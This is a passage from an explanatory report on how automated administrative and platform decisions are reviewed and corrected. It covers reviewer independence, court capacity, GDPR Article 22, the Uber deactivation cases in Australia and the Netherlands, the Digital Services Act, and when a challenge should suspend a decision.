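| A means of changing the result | Depends on how the system was designed | Usually comes from statute, unless the law sends the case back to the system |
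| Relevant information | Often only what the screen shows | The agency's file and anything the person brings |
| Freedom to disagree | Depends on managers and workload | Doesn't depend on the agency's approval |
| Suitable intentions | Targets and the employer's interests may get in the way | A duty to reach the correct decision, though habit may favour the agency |

Poland's profiling of unemployed people shows how an official can fail the third condition. Advisers were formally allowed to change the software's classification, but they had heavy workloads and little training. Some local managers, fearing scrutiny from above, also discouraged or prohibited changes, but an outside reviewer would not report to them.

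Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces its result, so most of his evidence is about people like the Polish advisers. He also criticises the right to ask for human review afterwards, because it puts the burden on people who have already been harmed and relies on reviewers who are bad at judging an algorithm's output. The first criticism applies fully to external review, but whether the second applies depends on what the reviewer does.

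The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that engineers automate a task because the computer does it better, then ask a person to check that the computer is doing it well. A tribunal with Ruth's payslips avoids this problem because it can work out what she earned without assessing the software. Fresh judgement is less useful when the decision is a prediction. If a model predicts that Ruth is unlikely to find work within a year, no document can settle the matter, and the tribunal can only substitute its own prediction. Green cites research in which algorithms predicted more accurately than public servants. The tribunal can still check the data and the law, but it has less reason to trust its own prediction over the model's.

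Omission errors are also likely to carry over into the review when the reviewer has only the agency's file. A tribunal with a heavy caseload may skim files for the same reasons an official does.

### Fifteen years of checking veterans' cases

A reviewer can have expertise, time and the full file and still make no difference to the result. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals over benefits from veterans and their families. People make these decisions, and the Board's quality review was internal, so the evidence bears only indirectly on external review of automated decisions. It is still valuable because cases went to reviewers at random.

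*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) describes how the programme worked. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft opinions for review by full-time staff lawyers. When the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it. Because the selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed drafts were alike on average, so if the review worked, courts should later have reversed a smaller share of the reviewed decisions.

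Ho and colleagues used data on nearly 600,000 cases and found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or won. The estimates were precise, so a small sample can't explain the result.

The explanation seems to be the standard the reviewers applied. The programme aimed both to measure the Board's accuracy and to reduce reversals, and Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that these aims conflicted. Each error the team recorded would have lowered the Board's reported accuracy. The Board claimed 94% accuracy for 2018, a year in which its output rose by 62%, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a commentary from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. The researchers dispute the accuracy figure. One of them, David Ames, had headed the Board's quality review office.

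Suppose a court would reverse 20 out of 100 drafts. If the reviewers object to only six drafts, all among those 20, and the judges fix them, the court will reverse only 14. If the court still reverses about 20, the reviewers are objecting to very little, objecting to the wrong things or failing to persuade the judges. The accuracy score can be high in any of these cases.

In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2020) studied quality checks at three federal agencies and found deep ambiguity about the purpose of the checks. The Board has since continued to check a random sample of drafts each month for types of error it defines itself, and it monitors what happens to its decisions in court. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the Board had not fully assessed the underlying causes of common errors.

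An external reviewer can have the same problem if its contract rewards speed or a low rate of reversals, or if the reviewed organisation decides what counts as an error. The law should set the reviewer's standard, and someone should compare the reviewer's results with those of a court or another body that is free to disagree.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer?

An insurer may send an outside reviewer hundreds of files a year, while each patient appears once. If the insurer also chooses the reviewer, it can influence the results without pressuring anyone. Suppose it divides its files equally between two firms of honest doctors. One firm reverses 30% of refusals and the other 45%, because their doctors judge borderline cases differently. If the insurer renews only the first firm's contract, its overall reversal rate falls from 37.5% to 30%, even though no doctor has changed an opinion.

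Who pays for a review matters less to the reviewer's independence than whether the payer can choose the reviewer. In California, the employer's side pays for independent medical review. A payer has little influence over a reviewer if a public body assigns the files at random, the fee is the same whatever the result, and the payer can't end the contract. It has far more if it can send future files to another reviewer.

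Fixed terms and rotation offer further protection. EDPS includes them among proposals by Laux (2023), who argues that institutions should plan for overseers who may make mistakes or grow too close to the people they oversee. Rotation can lose useful experience, since a reviewer who has seen 500 decisions from one system may recognise a fault that a newcomer would miss. A review body could reduce this loss by moving reviewers between systems and keeping a shared record of the faults they find.

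Formal independence doesn't guarantee independent judgement, as the Dutch courts showed when they deferred to the tax authority in the childcare benefit cases. The terms of access can also prevent outside experts from being useful. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review Ofqual's grading algorithm, but according to EDPS it faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. An expert who can't disclose a fault can't help the students it affects. Ofqual also had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

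Blind review can protect a reviewer's independence as well as measure errors. EDPS describes a version in which two people assess a case in parallel. A medical reviewer working alone could read the patient's records, write down a provisional view and only then open the insurer's refusal. The refusal might contain a good point, such as a safer alternative treatment, so the reviewer should be able to change the provisional view but have to say why. Blind review is harder for a tribunal, because the appeal papers usually describe the decision. A court on judicial review can't do it, because it has to examine the decision itself.

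Review bodies could also test their reviewers. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-ray scans and tell screeners at once whether they spotted them. A review body could add files with known errors, and some with correct decisions, to the ordinary caseload. It could then estimate the two quantities missing from the earlier overturn-rate formula, which are the share of wrong decisions that reviewers reverse and the share of correct decisions that they reverse by mistake. Reviewers should know that the tests take place, and nobody should issue a real decision on a test file.

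### Do courts have the capacity?

Haim (2024) argues in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* that courts lack the capacity to hold agencies to account for their algorithms. Judges generally don't have the technical expertise. Cases reach them only sporadically, partly because people may not know that an agency used an algorithm. The people who sue are those the agency refused or penalised, so courts don't see errors made in people's favour.

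Haim also expects courts to choose poor remedies. They tend to order more procedure, which can make a system slower without making it more accurate. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin court required written warnings about the COMPAS risk score. Haim reports that Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested such warnings in an experiment and found that they did not change how people used the software's advice.

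Haim places more hope in agencies' internal rules and quality checks, because agencies know their own systems and can adjust them repeatedly. The veterans' experiment is a strong reason for caution, as is the Australian job seekers' case, in which two agencies' internal checks missed the same error. Haim himself lists resistance, misaligned incentives and conflicting goals as obstacles to internal control, so an agency that knows enough to find a fault may have little wish to find it.

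Alshehri analysed judgments, official reports and expert submissions, and reaches a similar conclusion about expertise in British courts, tribunals and ombudsmen. Participants in a legal workshop said that courts lacked the technical expertise to assess automated systems. Researchers at another meeting said the same of the ombudsman who handles complaints about the health service. Alshehri thinks the judges in Bridges, a case about police use of facial recognition, struggled to understand the technical issues even with detailed expert evidence.

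Most of this is informed opinion, because the documents contain no test of how well reviewers find faults. Alshehri cites a 2024 survey in which judges complained about poor equipment, technical support and training. This is even weaker evidence, because a judge with poor equipment may still understand an expert's account of an algorithm. Better evidence would come from giving the same faulty case to several panels, some with a technical member and some without, and comparing how many of each kind found the error.

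Many disputes don't require the court to understand the software. The judge in the Houston teachers' case let their claim of unfair procedure go ahead without seeing the code. Kazim and Tomlinson identify established principles of English law that could apply to automation bias, though courts had not yet applied them in this way when they wrote. An official who follows a score automatically may have ignored relevant facts, failed to make proper enquiries or unlawfully given up a discretion. To apply these principles, a judge needs to know what the official read and did, which courts are used to establishing.

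The doubts about expertise are much stronger when the question is whether a model is accurate or treats groups fairly. English judges seldom admit expert evidence in judicial review, but they can allow it to explain a technical matter. The claimant usually has to find and pay the expert. Alshehri reports a proposal to give Canadian judges access to neutral technical experts instead. A court-appointed expert would spare claimants much of that cost and save the judge from choosing between two hired specialists. But a judge who doesn't understand the subject may defer to the expert as readily as an official defers to a computer. The risk is smaller if both sides can question the expert and if the expert runs tests that another specialist could repeat.

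Specialist panels include people with relevant knowledge among the decision-makers. British tribunals already use them in many disability benefit appeals, where a doctor and a member with experience of disability sit with the judge. A tribunal could add a technical member in the same way. Doing so in every appeal would make little sense, because most depend on facts such as how far a person can walk. A judge could ask for a technical member when several cases suggest a common fault or when the agency relies on a statistical score.

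Alshehri also recommends more training for judges, including in the basics of code, although judges in one survey showed limited interest in improving their technical knowledge. A short course might teach a judge which questions to ask, but probably not how to audit a model.

Technical staff at an ombudsman or regulator could do that work. Alshehri favours an ombudsman for automated decisions, who could investigate the data and the system's internal workings. Other British experts are less convinced, because existing bodies such as the health service ombudsman can't start an investigation on their own initiative. Gontarz proposes that an independent board of experts audit an agency's assessment of its system before the system is used, and that a supervisory authority investigate complaints. Courts would then review how the authority had handled the complaint, which is closer to their usual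 work.

The main advantage of permanent staff is that the cost is shared, as it is in a single challenge on behalf of many people. Ruth wouldn't pay a specialist 20,000 to examine the software behind a debt of 600, but if 200 people have the same debt, the examination costs 100 each. An ombudsman with its own analysts could justify the work if someone in the office notices that the 200 complaints have the same cause.

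## What legal powers turn a finding into a correction?

An ombudsman who traces 200 wrong debts to one line of code can usually only recommend that the agency change the code. If the agency declines, the people charged need a body that can order a correction.

### From recommending to prohibiting

Reviewers' powers differ in how much they leave to the organisation that made the mistake. The table starts with the weakest.

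| Power | A body that holds it | What the organisation can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a correction | The Commonwealth Ombudsman in Australia | Decline, or accept and then delay |
| Publish the finding | Britain's National Audit Office | Wait for public attention to pass |
| Order a reconsideration | An EU data protection authority, when a company has ignored a request for human review | Give the case to an employee who confirms the result |
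| Annul the decision | A court on judicial review | Make the same decision again by a better procedure |
| Substitute a new decision | An Australian merits tribunal | Obey in that case and treat everyone else as before |
| Order repayment | Australia's Fair Work Commission, a workplace tribunal that can order lost pay | Dispute the amount |
| Fine | The Dutch data protection authority | Treat the fine as a business cost |
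| Prohibit use of the system | Any EU data protection authority | Replace it with a similar system |

From the third row down, the organisation can usually also appeal, and ask for the order to wait until the appeal is over.

The ranking of legal powers is only a rough guide to results. DEWR accepted every recommendation in the job seekers' case, though the ombudsman couldn't compel it to, while the Department of Social Services responded to the tribunal's binding decision in FTXB with its own reading of the law.

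A strong power may also do nothing for the person who complained. If a regulator fines a company, the money goes to the state. A tribunal that substitutes its own decision gives the person everything she asked for but does not change the software. A court can annul a single decision or, as in the South African grant case, the regulations behind millions of decisions.

### One wrong debt, two kinds of review

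The merits tribunal that heard Ruth Keane's case found that she owed nothing and replaced the agency's decision with its own. If her country had no such tribunal and she had gone to court for judicial review instead, the result would have depended on why the court found the debt unlawful.

The court might hold that the agency should have let Ruth comment before it issued the notice. It would then annul the debt and send the case back. The agency could write to Ruth, wait 14 days, and run the same software on the same tax record. The software would again find 2,700 in March and produce a debt of 600. The agency would have fixed its procedure but would still be charging Ruth a debt she doesn't owe.

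The court might instead hold that the statute counts earnings in the month the work was done. The agency would have to follow that reading, and an official who recalculated the debt by hand would cancel it. But if the official reran the case through the software before anyone had changed the rule, the debt would return, and Ruth would have a very strong case for going back to court.

If the employer had mistyped her wages, the court would usually not decide what she had earned. At most, it could find that the agency had failed to make proper enquiries and tell the agency to make them.

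A court can stop an agency from repeating an error if it specifies how the agency must decide next time, for instance without the faulty rule and by a set date. The court can seldom make the decision itself. In England, a court on judicial review may substitute its own decision only if a court or tribunal made the original one, a legal error invalidated it, and the law allowed only one answer. An agency's debt notice doesn't meet the first condition, however obvious the answer is.

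Judicial review can also miss the part of a dispute that the person cares about. Head Topics' *Judge Orders Uber Driver to Pay Costs After AI-Generated Appeal Dismissed* describes an Australian driver who lost his Uber account in 2025 after complaints from passengers. He lost before the Fair Work Commission, lost again before its appeal bench, and asked the Federal Court to quash the appeal ruling. One of his arguments was that the first hearing had been unfair, but the court was reviewing only the second, and the judge dismissed the case. (A chatbot had helped him write his submissions, which the judge called "quasi-legal nonsense". He has to pay Uber's costs.)

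Merits review is therefore the better remedy for most individual errors, provided that the law lets the tribunal replace the wrong decision with its own. According to The New Daily, some Australian programs allow a tribunal only to order another assessment by the same system. A tribunal's decision also binds the agency only in that case, so an agency can lose repeatedly and keep sending the same notices, as happened in the Australian debt scheme known as Robodebt.

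### What Article 22 gives, and what it leaves out

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This starting point is stronger than a right to human review, which is how people often describe the article. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

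Two of the three exceptions, contract and consent, explicitly require that the person can contest the decision with a human being, as the law firm Mills & Reeve explains in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). The third exception applies when a law authorises the automation, and that law must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

Article 22 provides for human intervention "on the part of the controller", the body responsible for using the data, so the reviewer works for that organisation. If Ruth's lender refused her loan automatically, it could give her objection to one of its own loan officers. This would be internal review, with the same weaknesses as when an officer at the benefit agency rechecked her debt. To get an independent reviewer, Ruth would have to use other parts of the GDPR, which let her complain to the data protection authority or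 go to court, and claim compensation for any damage.

An employee's nominal review, or routine approval of whatever the system recommends, is unlikely to be sufficient, according to the National Law Review. In draft guidance of March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority argued that human assessors need genuine power to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. PPC Land also cites a survey by the regulator in which almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a person to step in.

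Article 22, including its right to contest, does not apply when a person takes a meaningful part in the first decision. Someone misjudged by an official using software therefore has fewer rights under this article than someone misjudged by the software alone.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, generally permits significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that a British company can now rely on its "legitimate interests", a flexible legal ground that the EU does not accept for such decisions. The company must still tell people about the decisions and let them contest the result, including through human review. The firm warns that this doesn't mean Uber's treatment of its drivers would have been lawful in Britain.

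The two laws hardly differ on external review, because under both the reviewer works for the organisation. The British Act changes when a company may automate decisions, but leaves the company to check its own mistakes. The EU may move in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land reports that the text would explicitly allow a company to automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

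### Two Uber drivers in Australia

Australia gives platform workers an external reviewer, which Article 22 does not. Under a law passed in 2024, people who have worked through a platform for at least six months can challenge an "unfair deactivation", the loss of their account, before the Fair Work Commission. The Commission can order the platform to restore the account and make up lost pay.

In May 2026 it did so for a driver about whom passengers had made 16 complaints since December 2022. The accusations included speeding, verbal abuse, sexual comments and touching a passenger without consent. He denied them, and Uber repeatedly told him a matter was resolved or let it drop. After the last complaint, Uber sent him a notice that mentioned "multiple instances of discrimination", and two weeks later it closed his account.

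Commissioner Oanh Thi Tran found the notices too vague for anyone to answer. When the driver asked for details of some complaints, a chatbot gave him "nonsensical" replies, according to Information Age's *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving*. Tran also held that Uber should have made further enquiries. McNamara (2026), in *Remuneration and reactivation for driver after Uber failed to handle misconduct complaints*, adds that Tran thought it unfair for Uber to rely on complaints it had told the driver were closed.

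Automation played a limited part here. The news site Head Topics says a chatbot handled the driver's whole appeal to Uber, while Information Age mentions the chatbot only as the source of the useless replies. Neither reports that software decided to remove him, so the case is weak evidence about automated decisions, though it is good evidence about automated complaint handling.

A ruling from the previous month fits the subject better. Umair Ayyub delivered food for Uber Eats in Canberra and lost his account in July 2025 because too few customers and merchants had given him a thumbs-up. HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* describes the system. Software tracked his satisfaction rating against a minimum of 85%, sent the warnings, and issued the preliminary notice of deactivation without anyone's involvement. A team in the Philippines or India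 then read his reply, but could consider only five prescribed matters, which did not include Canberra's parking or the difficulty of delivering to apartment blocks.

Ayyub's rating was based on little data. Of his last 100 rated trips before the notice, 20 had a thumbs-down, nine of them without any explanation. Only 7.2% of deliveries received a rating. If that rate held for Ayyub, his 100 rated trips represented about 1,400 deliveries, and 1.4% of those drew a thumbs-down. Uber Eats also required a score of 85% over the last 10 rated trips, which in practice meant nine positive ratings out of ten. It had not told drivers how it combined this test with a running average. Ayyub scored 85.7% in the period after his final warning, but older ratings kept his average below the threshold.

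On appeal, a three-member Full Bench of the Commission ruled that Ayyub's deactivation was unfair. The members found the threshold unreasonable as Uber Eats had applied it, partly because the company counted ratings from before he knew of the standard. They also read the official code on deactivation as requiring a human to weigh the relevant considerations. The overseas team had not been free to do that, so its involvement did not meet the requirement.

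Ayyub won an order restoring his account and covering his lost pay, nine months after he lost the work. The ruling should also help other drivers, because a Full Bench's reading of the code carries weight in later cases. But the Commission did not order Uber Eats to redesign its rating software, and a driver who doesn't apply to it may never benefit.

A platform that voluntarily restores a worker's account can still be ordered to reactivate it. In *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), Uber had already given a deactivated driver his access back, but the Fair Work Commission still made a formal reactivation order and told the parties to work out his lost pay.

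### The Dutch fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority ruled that these decisions broke the ban in Article 22 and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

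According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, the case began in 2020, when a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, brought CNIL a collective complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. The complaint went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It had already led to fines of €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for sending their data to the United States. Uber is contesting both fines.

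In a Reuters report carried by CNA as *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber disputed a central fact, saying it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number leaves out other years and all temporary suspensions, so it understates how many people the software affected. But the authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, so the amount is a poor guide to what drivers lost. PPC Land calculates that the fine is a little under half of the legal maximum, which is 4% of turnover, or about €1.78 billion.

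| | Driver with 16 complaints | Umair Ayyub | Dutch fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Answered some of his questions | Measured ratings, sent warnings and issued the preliminary notice | Suspended drivers and, the authority found, removed some permanently |
| Time to a ruling | Almost a year after deactivation | Nine months after deactivation | About six years after the complaint |
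| What the individual gained | An order for his account and lost pay, which Uber appealed | An order for his account and lost pay | No money or account from the fine itself |
| What changed in the system | Nothing by order | A precedent on human judgement | Nothing by the fine; Uber had already stopped |

Uber stopped the practices before the authority announced the fine. It may have stopped because of the investigation, but the published summaries don't include its reasons. The fine's main effect could be on other companies, which now know that automatic deactivation may cost hundreds of millions, but also that such a fine may be annulled. PPC Land cites an analysis from May 2026 in which close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was still under challenge.

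Drivers need a separate case to recover their own losses. The Swiss group PersonalData.io, which helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

Article 22 can produce an individual remedy when a court applies it. In 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate and compensate five British drivers and one Dutch driver who said its algorithm had wrongly dismissed them for fraud (Computer Weekly, *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*). UNLEASH (2021) reported that Uber had a week to comply, and would then owe €5,000 for each day of delay, capped at €50,000 after ten days. The judgment is a weak test of the drivers' case because the court gave it by default. Uber said it hadn't known about the proceedings and planned to appeal.

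### Review without binding force

The EU's Digital Services Act provides an option between complaining to the company and suing it. Since February 2024, people in the EU have been able to take disputes over removed posts or suspended accounts to private bodies certified by national regulators. Platforms use software to make many of these removals and suspensions. The reviewers are independent, but under the Act they cannot impose a binding solution, and the platform only has to engage with them in good faith.

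The Act relies on fees to give platforms an incentive. The user pays a nominal fee or nothing. The platform pays the body's fees if it loses, and it normally can't recover them from the user if it wins. It is therefore cheaper for the platform to correct an obvious mistake through its own complaints process than to defend it before an outside body. The user also chooses the body, which reverses the problem of insurers choosing their own reviewers. The Act forbids linking reviewers' pay to the outcome, but a body known for siding with users could still attract more cases and more fees.

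The reversal rate of such a body can't show whether the scheme works. Suppose users bring 1,000 disputes, the body finds for them in 500, and the platform restores 300 posts or accounts. The reversal rate is 50%, but only 30% of the disputes end in a correction. If the platform sent no evidence in some of the other 200 cases, the body may have decided them on the user's account alone, and part of the 50% would reflect missing evidence rather than the platform's errors.

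The share of decisions the platform carries out, 60% in this example, matters more because carrying out a decision is the last step in correcting an error. The Act requires platforms to publish this share, so a regulator can compare companies and ask why one of them ignores its reviewers. However, platforms calculate the figure themselves, and it does not show whether a post was restored in time to be useful. A body has up to 90 days to decide, or 180 in a very complex dispute, and an election or a sale may be over by then. Restoring one post also does not oblige the platform to adjust the software that removed it.

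If the platform ignores a user, she can still sue, but a court will treat the body's decision as an opinion. This may be tolerable if the dispute is over a holiday photograph, but it is much less so if she runs her shop through the suspended account.

### Objections to binding powers

Binding review costs more because people fight harder over a decision they will have to obey. The extra cost isn't always worth paying. Suppose a recommendation costs 100 per case, a binding hearing costs 250, and both reviewers spot the same errors. Recommendations are then the cheaper way to obtain a correction if organisations follow more than 40% of them (100 ÷ 250).

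That calculation gives equal weight to all corrections. An organisation will probably follow recommendations that cost it little and decline expensive ones, such as correcting a systematic error. With 80% compliance, the 20% it declines could account for most of the money at stake. Non-binding review suits small disputes with organisations that usually comply, but someone who has lost her income needs a binding order.

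The Uber cases support the complaint that rulings are inconsistent. Uber's regional head of safety, Nicole Ashcroft, says in Head Topics' *Uber appeals against order to reinstate driver after 16 misconduct allegations* that commissioners often interpret the rules differently. Two earlier decisions found the 85% threshold reasonable, but the Full Bench reached the opposite result for Ayyub. HRD notes that the earlier drivers represented themselves, while Ayyub had a union and a barrister who raised points nobody had argued before. Some of the inconsistency therefore came from unequal access to representation.

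An appeal bench can settle differences between reviewers, but other people may have to wait for its decision. In FairWorkMate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026), a commissioner put another Uber driver's case on hold until a Full Bench had decided how to read the deactivation law. The European dispute bodies have no appeal bench above them, so two of them could keep deciding the same question differently. Making reviewers' decisions non-binding lets the organisation choose which ones to follow but doesn't make them consistent.

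The hardest objection to answer is that reviewers may replace a policy with their own judgement while other people bear the risk. Uber argues that it should need only a reasonable belief that a driver is dangerous, and that the Commission in effect requires it to prove that each event happened. This argument has some merit. If each of the 16 complaints had a 20% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all were false would be 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. But complaints aren't independent if passengers share a prejudice against a driver, and the calculation doesn't show whether a true complaint concerned touching a passenger or using a phone. Uber could also have asked the passengers for more detail, though it says it sometimes avoids this because asking might retraumatise them.

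Commissioner Tran applied a code that requires specific reasons and proper enquiries. She did not say that platforms must tolerate dangerous drivers. If the code strikes the wrong balance, the government can change it, and it has announced changes that let platforms describe sexual harassment allegations in general terms, without details that identify the passenger. The changes come too late for this case, and they will make it harder for an innocent driver to answer a false allegation.

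Since *Drake (No 2)*, a 1979 deportation case, Australian merits tribunals have normally followed lawful ministerial policy unless there are strong reasons not to, such as an unjust result in the case before them. The tribunal that cancelled Ruth's debt could likewise correct the month in which the agency had counted her wages, but it would have to apply the monthly earnings limit of 1,000 even if its members thought people should be able to earn 1,200 before losing the benefit.

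## When should a challenge delay the consequences of a decision?

The tribunal cancelled Ruth Keane's debt only after the agency had taken an instalment, which it could easily repay. If the agency had stopped her whole benefit instead, she might have lost her flat before the hearing, and the tribunal could not have given it back.

Suspensive effect is a rule that stops an organisation from enforcing a decision while a challenge to it is pending. If suspension is automatic, the agency has to stop collecting as soon as Ruth files her appeal. If it is available only on request, the agency can go on collecting until a judge or official agrees to a pause. If the law provides no suspension, Ruth pays now and gets her money back if she wins.

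Suspending the decision keeps a late correction useful, because Ruth still has her flat when the correction arrives. It doesn't help anyone find an error, since the tribunal would look at the same payslips either way.

Suspension may also change how both sides behave. People who owe money gain time by appealing, so an automatic pause can attract weak cases. The agency has more reason to act quickly, because it can't collect until the case ends. But it can avoid the rule by withholding payment before it makes an appealable decision. HMRC, whatever its reasons, stopped Child Benefit as soon as it opened its enquiries, before deciding whether the families were still entitled.

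Suspending a decision also does little for someone whose first application for a grant was refused. She still isn't paid, so she needs a judge who can order a provisional payment.

### What European law suspends

In Germany, an objection or court action against an administrative decision normally suspends it automatically. A homeowner who challenges an order to demolish her garage can usually keep it until the case ends, unless the authority orders immediate enforcement and gives its reasons in writing. Taxes and other public charges are an exception: people have to pay them even while disputing them, because the state depends on a steady income. The authority should grant a pause if there are serious doubts about the charge or if paying would cause undue hardship, and a court can order one if the authority refuses. Separate laws let authorities cut many current social benefits despite a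 challenge.

In French law, by contrast, a challenge does not normally suspend the decision, and the person has to ask a judge for an urgent suspension. According to the government's guide, Service-Public's *Dispute with the administration*, the case must be urgent, meaning that enforcement would harm the person seriously and soon, and there must be serious doubt about whether the decision is lawful. The judge also weighs the person's interests against the public interest. If the decision is a refusal, the judge can order a provisional measure, such as a temporary residence permit.

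The applicant doesn't need a lawyer but must also file a separate action to annul the decision. The judge can reject a hopeless application without a hearing, and otherwise normally rules between 48 hours and a month after the hearing. If the judge rejects the application, the applicant has a month to confirm that she wants to continue the main case, or the court treats it as abandoned. An applicant who misses the letter about this deadline could therefore lose a good case because she asked to pause the decision.

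For taxes, the two countries' rules are reversed. A French taxpayer who disputes a bill can defer payment by asking to do so in her complaint, but she must offer security if she disputes more than 4,500 euros.

The test of serious doubt is easier to meet for some automated errors than for others. Ruth could have met it with a payslip. A person with a bad risk score may need the model's records to raise any doubt, and she is unlikely to have them when she applies for a pause.

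A right to ask for suspension also gives little protection if the authority can act before the judge answers. In 2007 French officials deported Luan de Souza Ribeiro from French Guiana to Brazil less than an hour after he had asked a court to stop them. That evening the court found his urgent request pointless because he had already gone. Nine months later it ruled that the removal order had been unlawful. People made all these decisions, but software can carry out an order even faster.

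The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2012 that France had denied a man an effective remedy against his removal. His case concerned family life, and in such cases the court requires a real chance of independent examination before removal, but does not require that a challenge automatically suspend the removal. The court is stricter when the harm would be irreversible. In *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007), it held that a person who faces a real risk of torture after removal must have a remedy that automatically suspends it.

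Under EU asylum law, some appeals suspend a decision automatically and others do so only on request. *Suspensive effect of an appeal*, a summary by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), describes how this worked in 2022. Poland's Supreme Administrative Court confirmed that an appeal does not suspend a decision to reject an asylum application as inadmissible. In Cyprus, people whose repeat applications the authorities had found inadmissible had to ask the court separately for permission to stay, but the rules contained no procedure for asking until 2022. The EU has since replaced the directive behind these rules with a regulation that keeps both kinds of suspension.

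### One tax notice in eleven legal systems

How much a pause matters depends on how long the dispute lasts, and that length depends partly on what a court can do. De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* compares how eleven legal systems would treat the same invented tax notice. The notice, produced by an algorithm that looks for fraud, requires a taxpayer to pay extra tax and a penalty for 2022. The only reason given is that the algorithm produced it, although the taxpayer's income and tax payments were the same as the year before.

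The taxpayer could challenge the notice in court in every system. In Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, the missing reasons would be enough to annul it, and in Britain they would probably make it unlawful. In Germany, the problem would be the lack of evidence. Estonia allows an automatic order only if a computer can verify all the conditions for making it. In many countries, the taxpayer could therefore raise serious doubt about the notice without knowing anything about the algorithm. This matters because French law would withhold the source code of a system that detects tax fraud.

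The systems differ more in what happens before and after the court hearing.

| | Step before court | What the court can do |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | None; the tax authority can't review the notice | Make a new decision itself |
| Germany | Compulsory appeal to the tax authority | Annul the notice or set the correct tax |
| France | Compulsory claim to the tax authority | Cancel or reduce the tax |
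| Netherlands | Compulsory review by the tax authority | Order a new decision by a set date, with instructions |
| United Kingdom | Compulsory exchange of letters with the authority | Quash the notice and declare how the authority should decide |

Suppose each stage takes six months. An Austrian taxpayer would have the right figure after six months and a German one after a year. A Dutch taxpayer might wait 18 months for the internal review, the court case and the new decision. If all three had to pay at the start, the Dutch taxpayer would be without the money three times as long as the Austrian. A country whose courts send cases back therefore has more reason to suspend payment, and the suspension should last until the authority makes its new decision.

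De Bellis also notes that automated systems in the American cases demanded payment immediately. She thinks an American court would be less likely to object if the algorithm only flagged a person, who then had a chance to send documents.

### From Goldberg to Mathews

American courts usually ask whether a person should have had a hearing before the government took something away. Requiring that hearing works much like an automatic pause, because the government can't act until the hearing is over.

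In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court considered New York's practice of stopping welfare payments on a caseworker's decision and offering a full hearing only afterwards. The court held that the hearing had to come first, because a person who is wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while she waits. It accepted that the state would pay some people who were not entitled to welfare and would never recover the money. Justice Hugo Black warned in dissent that officials would respond by investigating new applicants for longer before paying them anything. If he was right, the ruling would protect people already on welfare but harm some who were still waiting for it.

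Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court refused to extend this protection to disability benefits. George Eldridge had lost his after officials reviewed his medical reports and a questionnaire. The court weighed three things:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

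The court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on financial need, that doctors' reports are more reliable than the evidence in many welfare disputes, and that Eldridge could get his money back if he won. But his other losses were harder to reverse. According to the dissent, the bank had foreclosed on his home, and his family had lost their furniture and had to sleep in one bed. The court also acknowledged that people typically waited more than a year for a decision after a hearing.

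The two sides disagreed about the risk of error because they used different overturn rates. Reviewers had reversed 58.6% of the decisions appealed at one stage, but only 3.3% of all decisions. The court treated both figures with caution, partly because people could submit new evidence on appeal. Neither figure measured the actual error rate, which the second part of the test requires.

Congress later provided by statute what the court had refused. Since 1983, people have been able to keep their disability payments while they appeal a finding that they have recovered. They normally have to request this within ten days of receiving the notice, and may have to repay the money if they lose. Similarly, a household receiving food assistance has 90 days to request a hearing, but may have to do so within about ten to keep its benefits in the meantime. The short deadline discourages some weak appeals,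 but it also excludes people who open the notice late.

### When is a pause worth its cost?

The court in Mathews never put numbers on its three factors. In 1986 Judge Richard Posner proposed a formula for deciding when to order a temporary halt in a business dispute, and the same reasoning applies here. A reviewer should suspend a decision if:

p × H > (1 − p) × D

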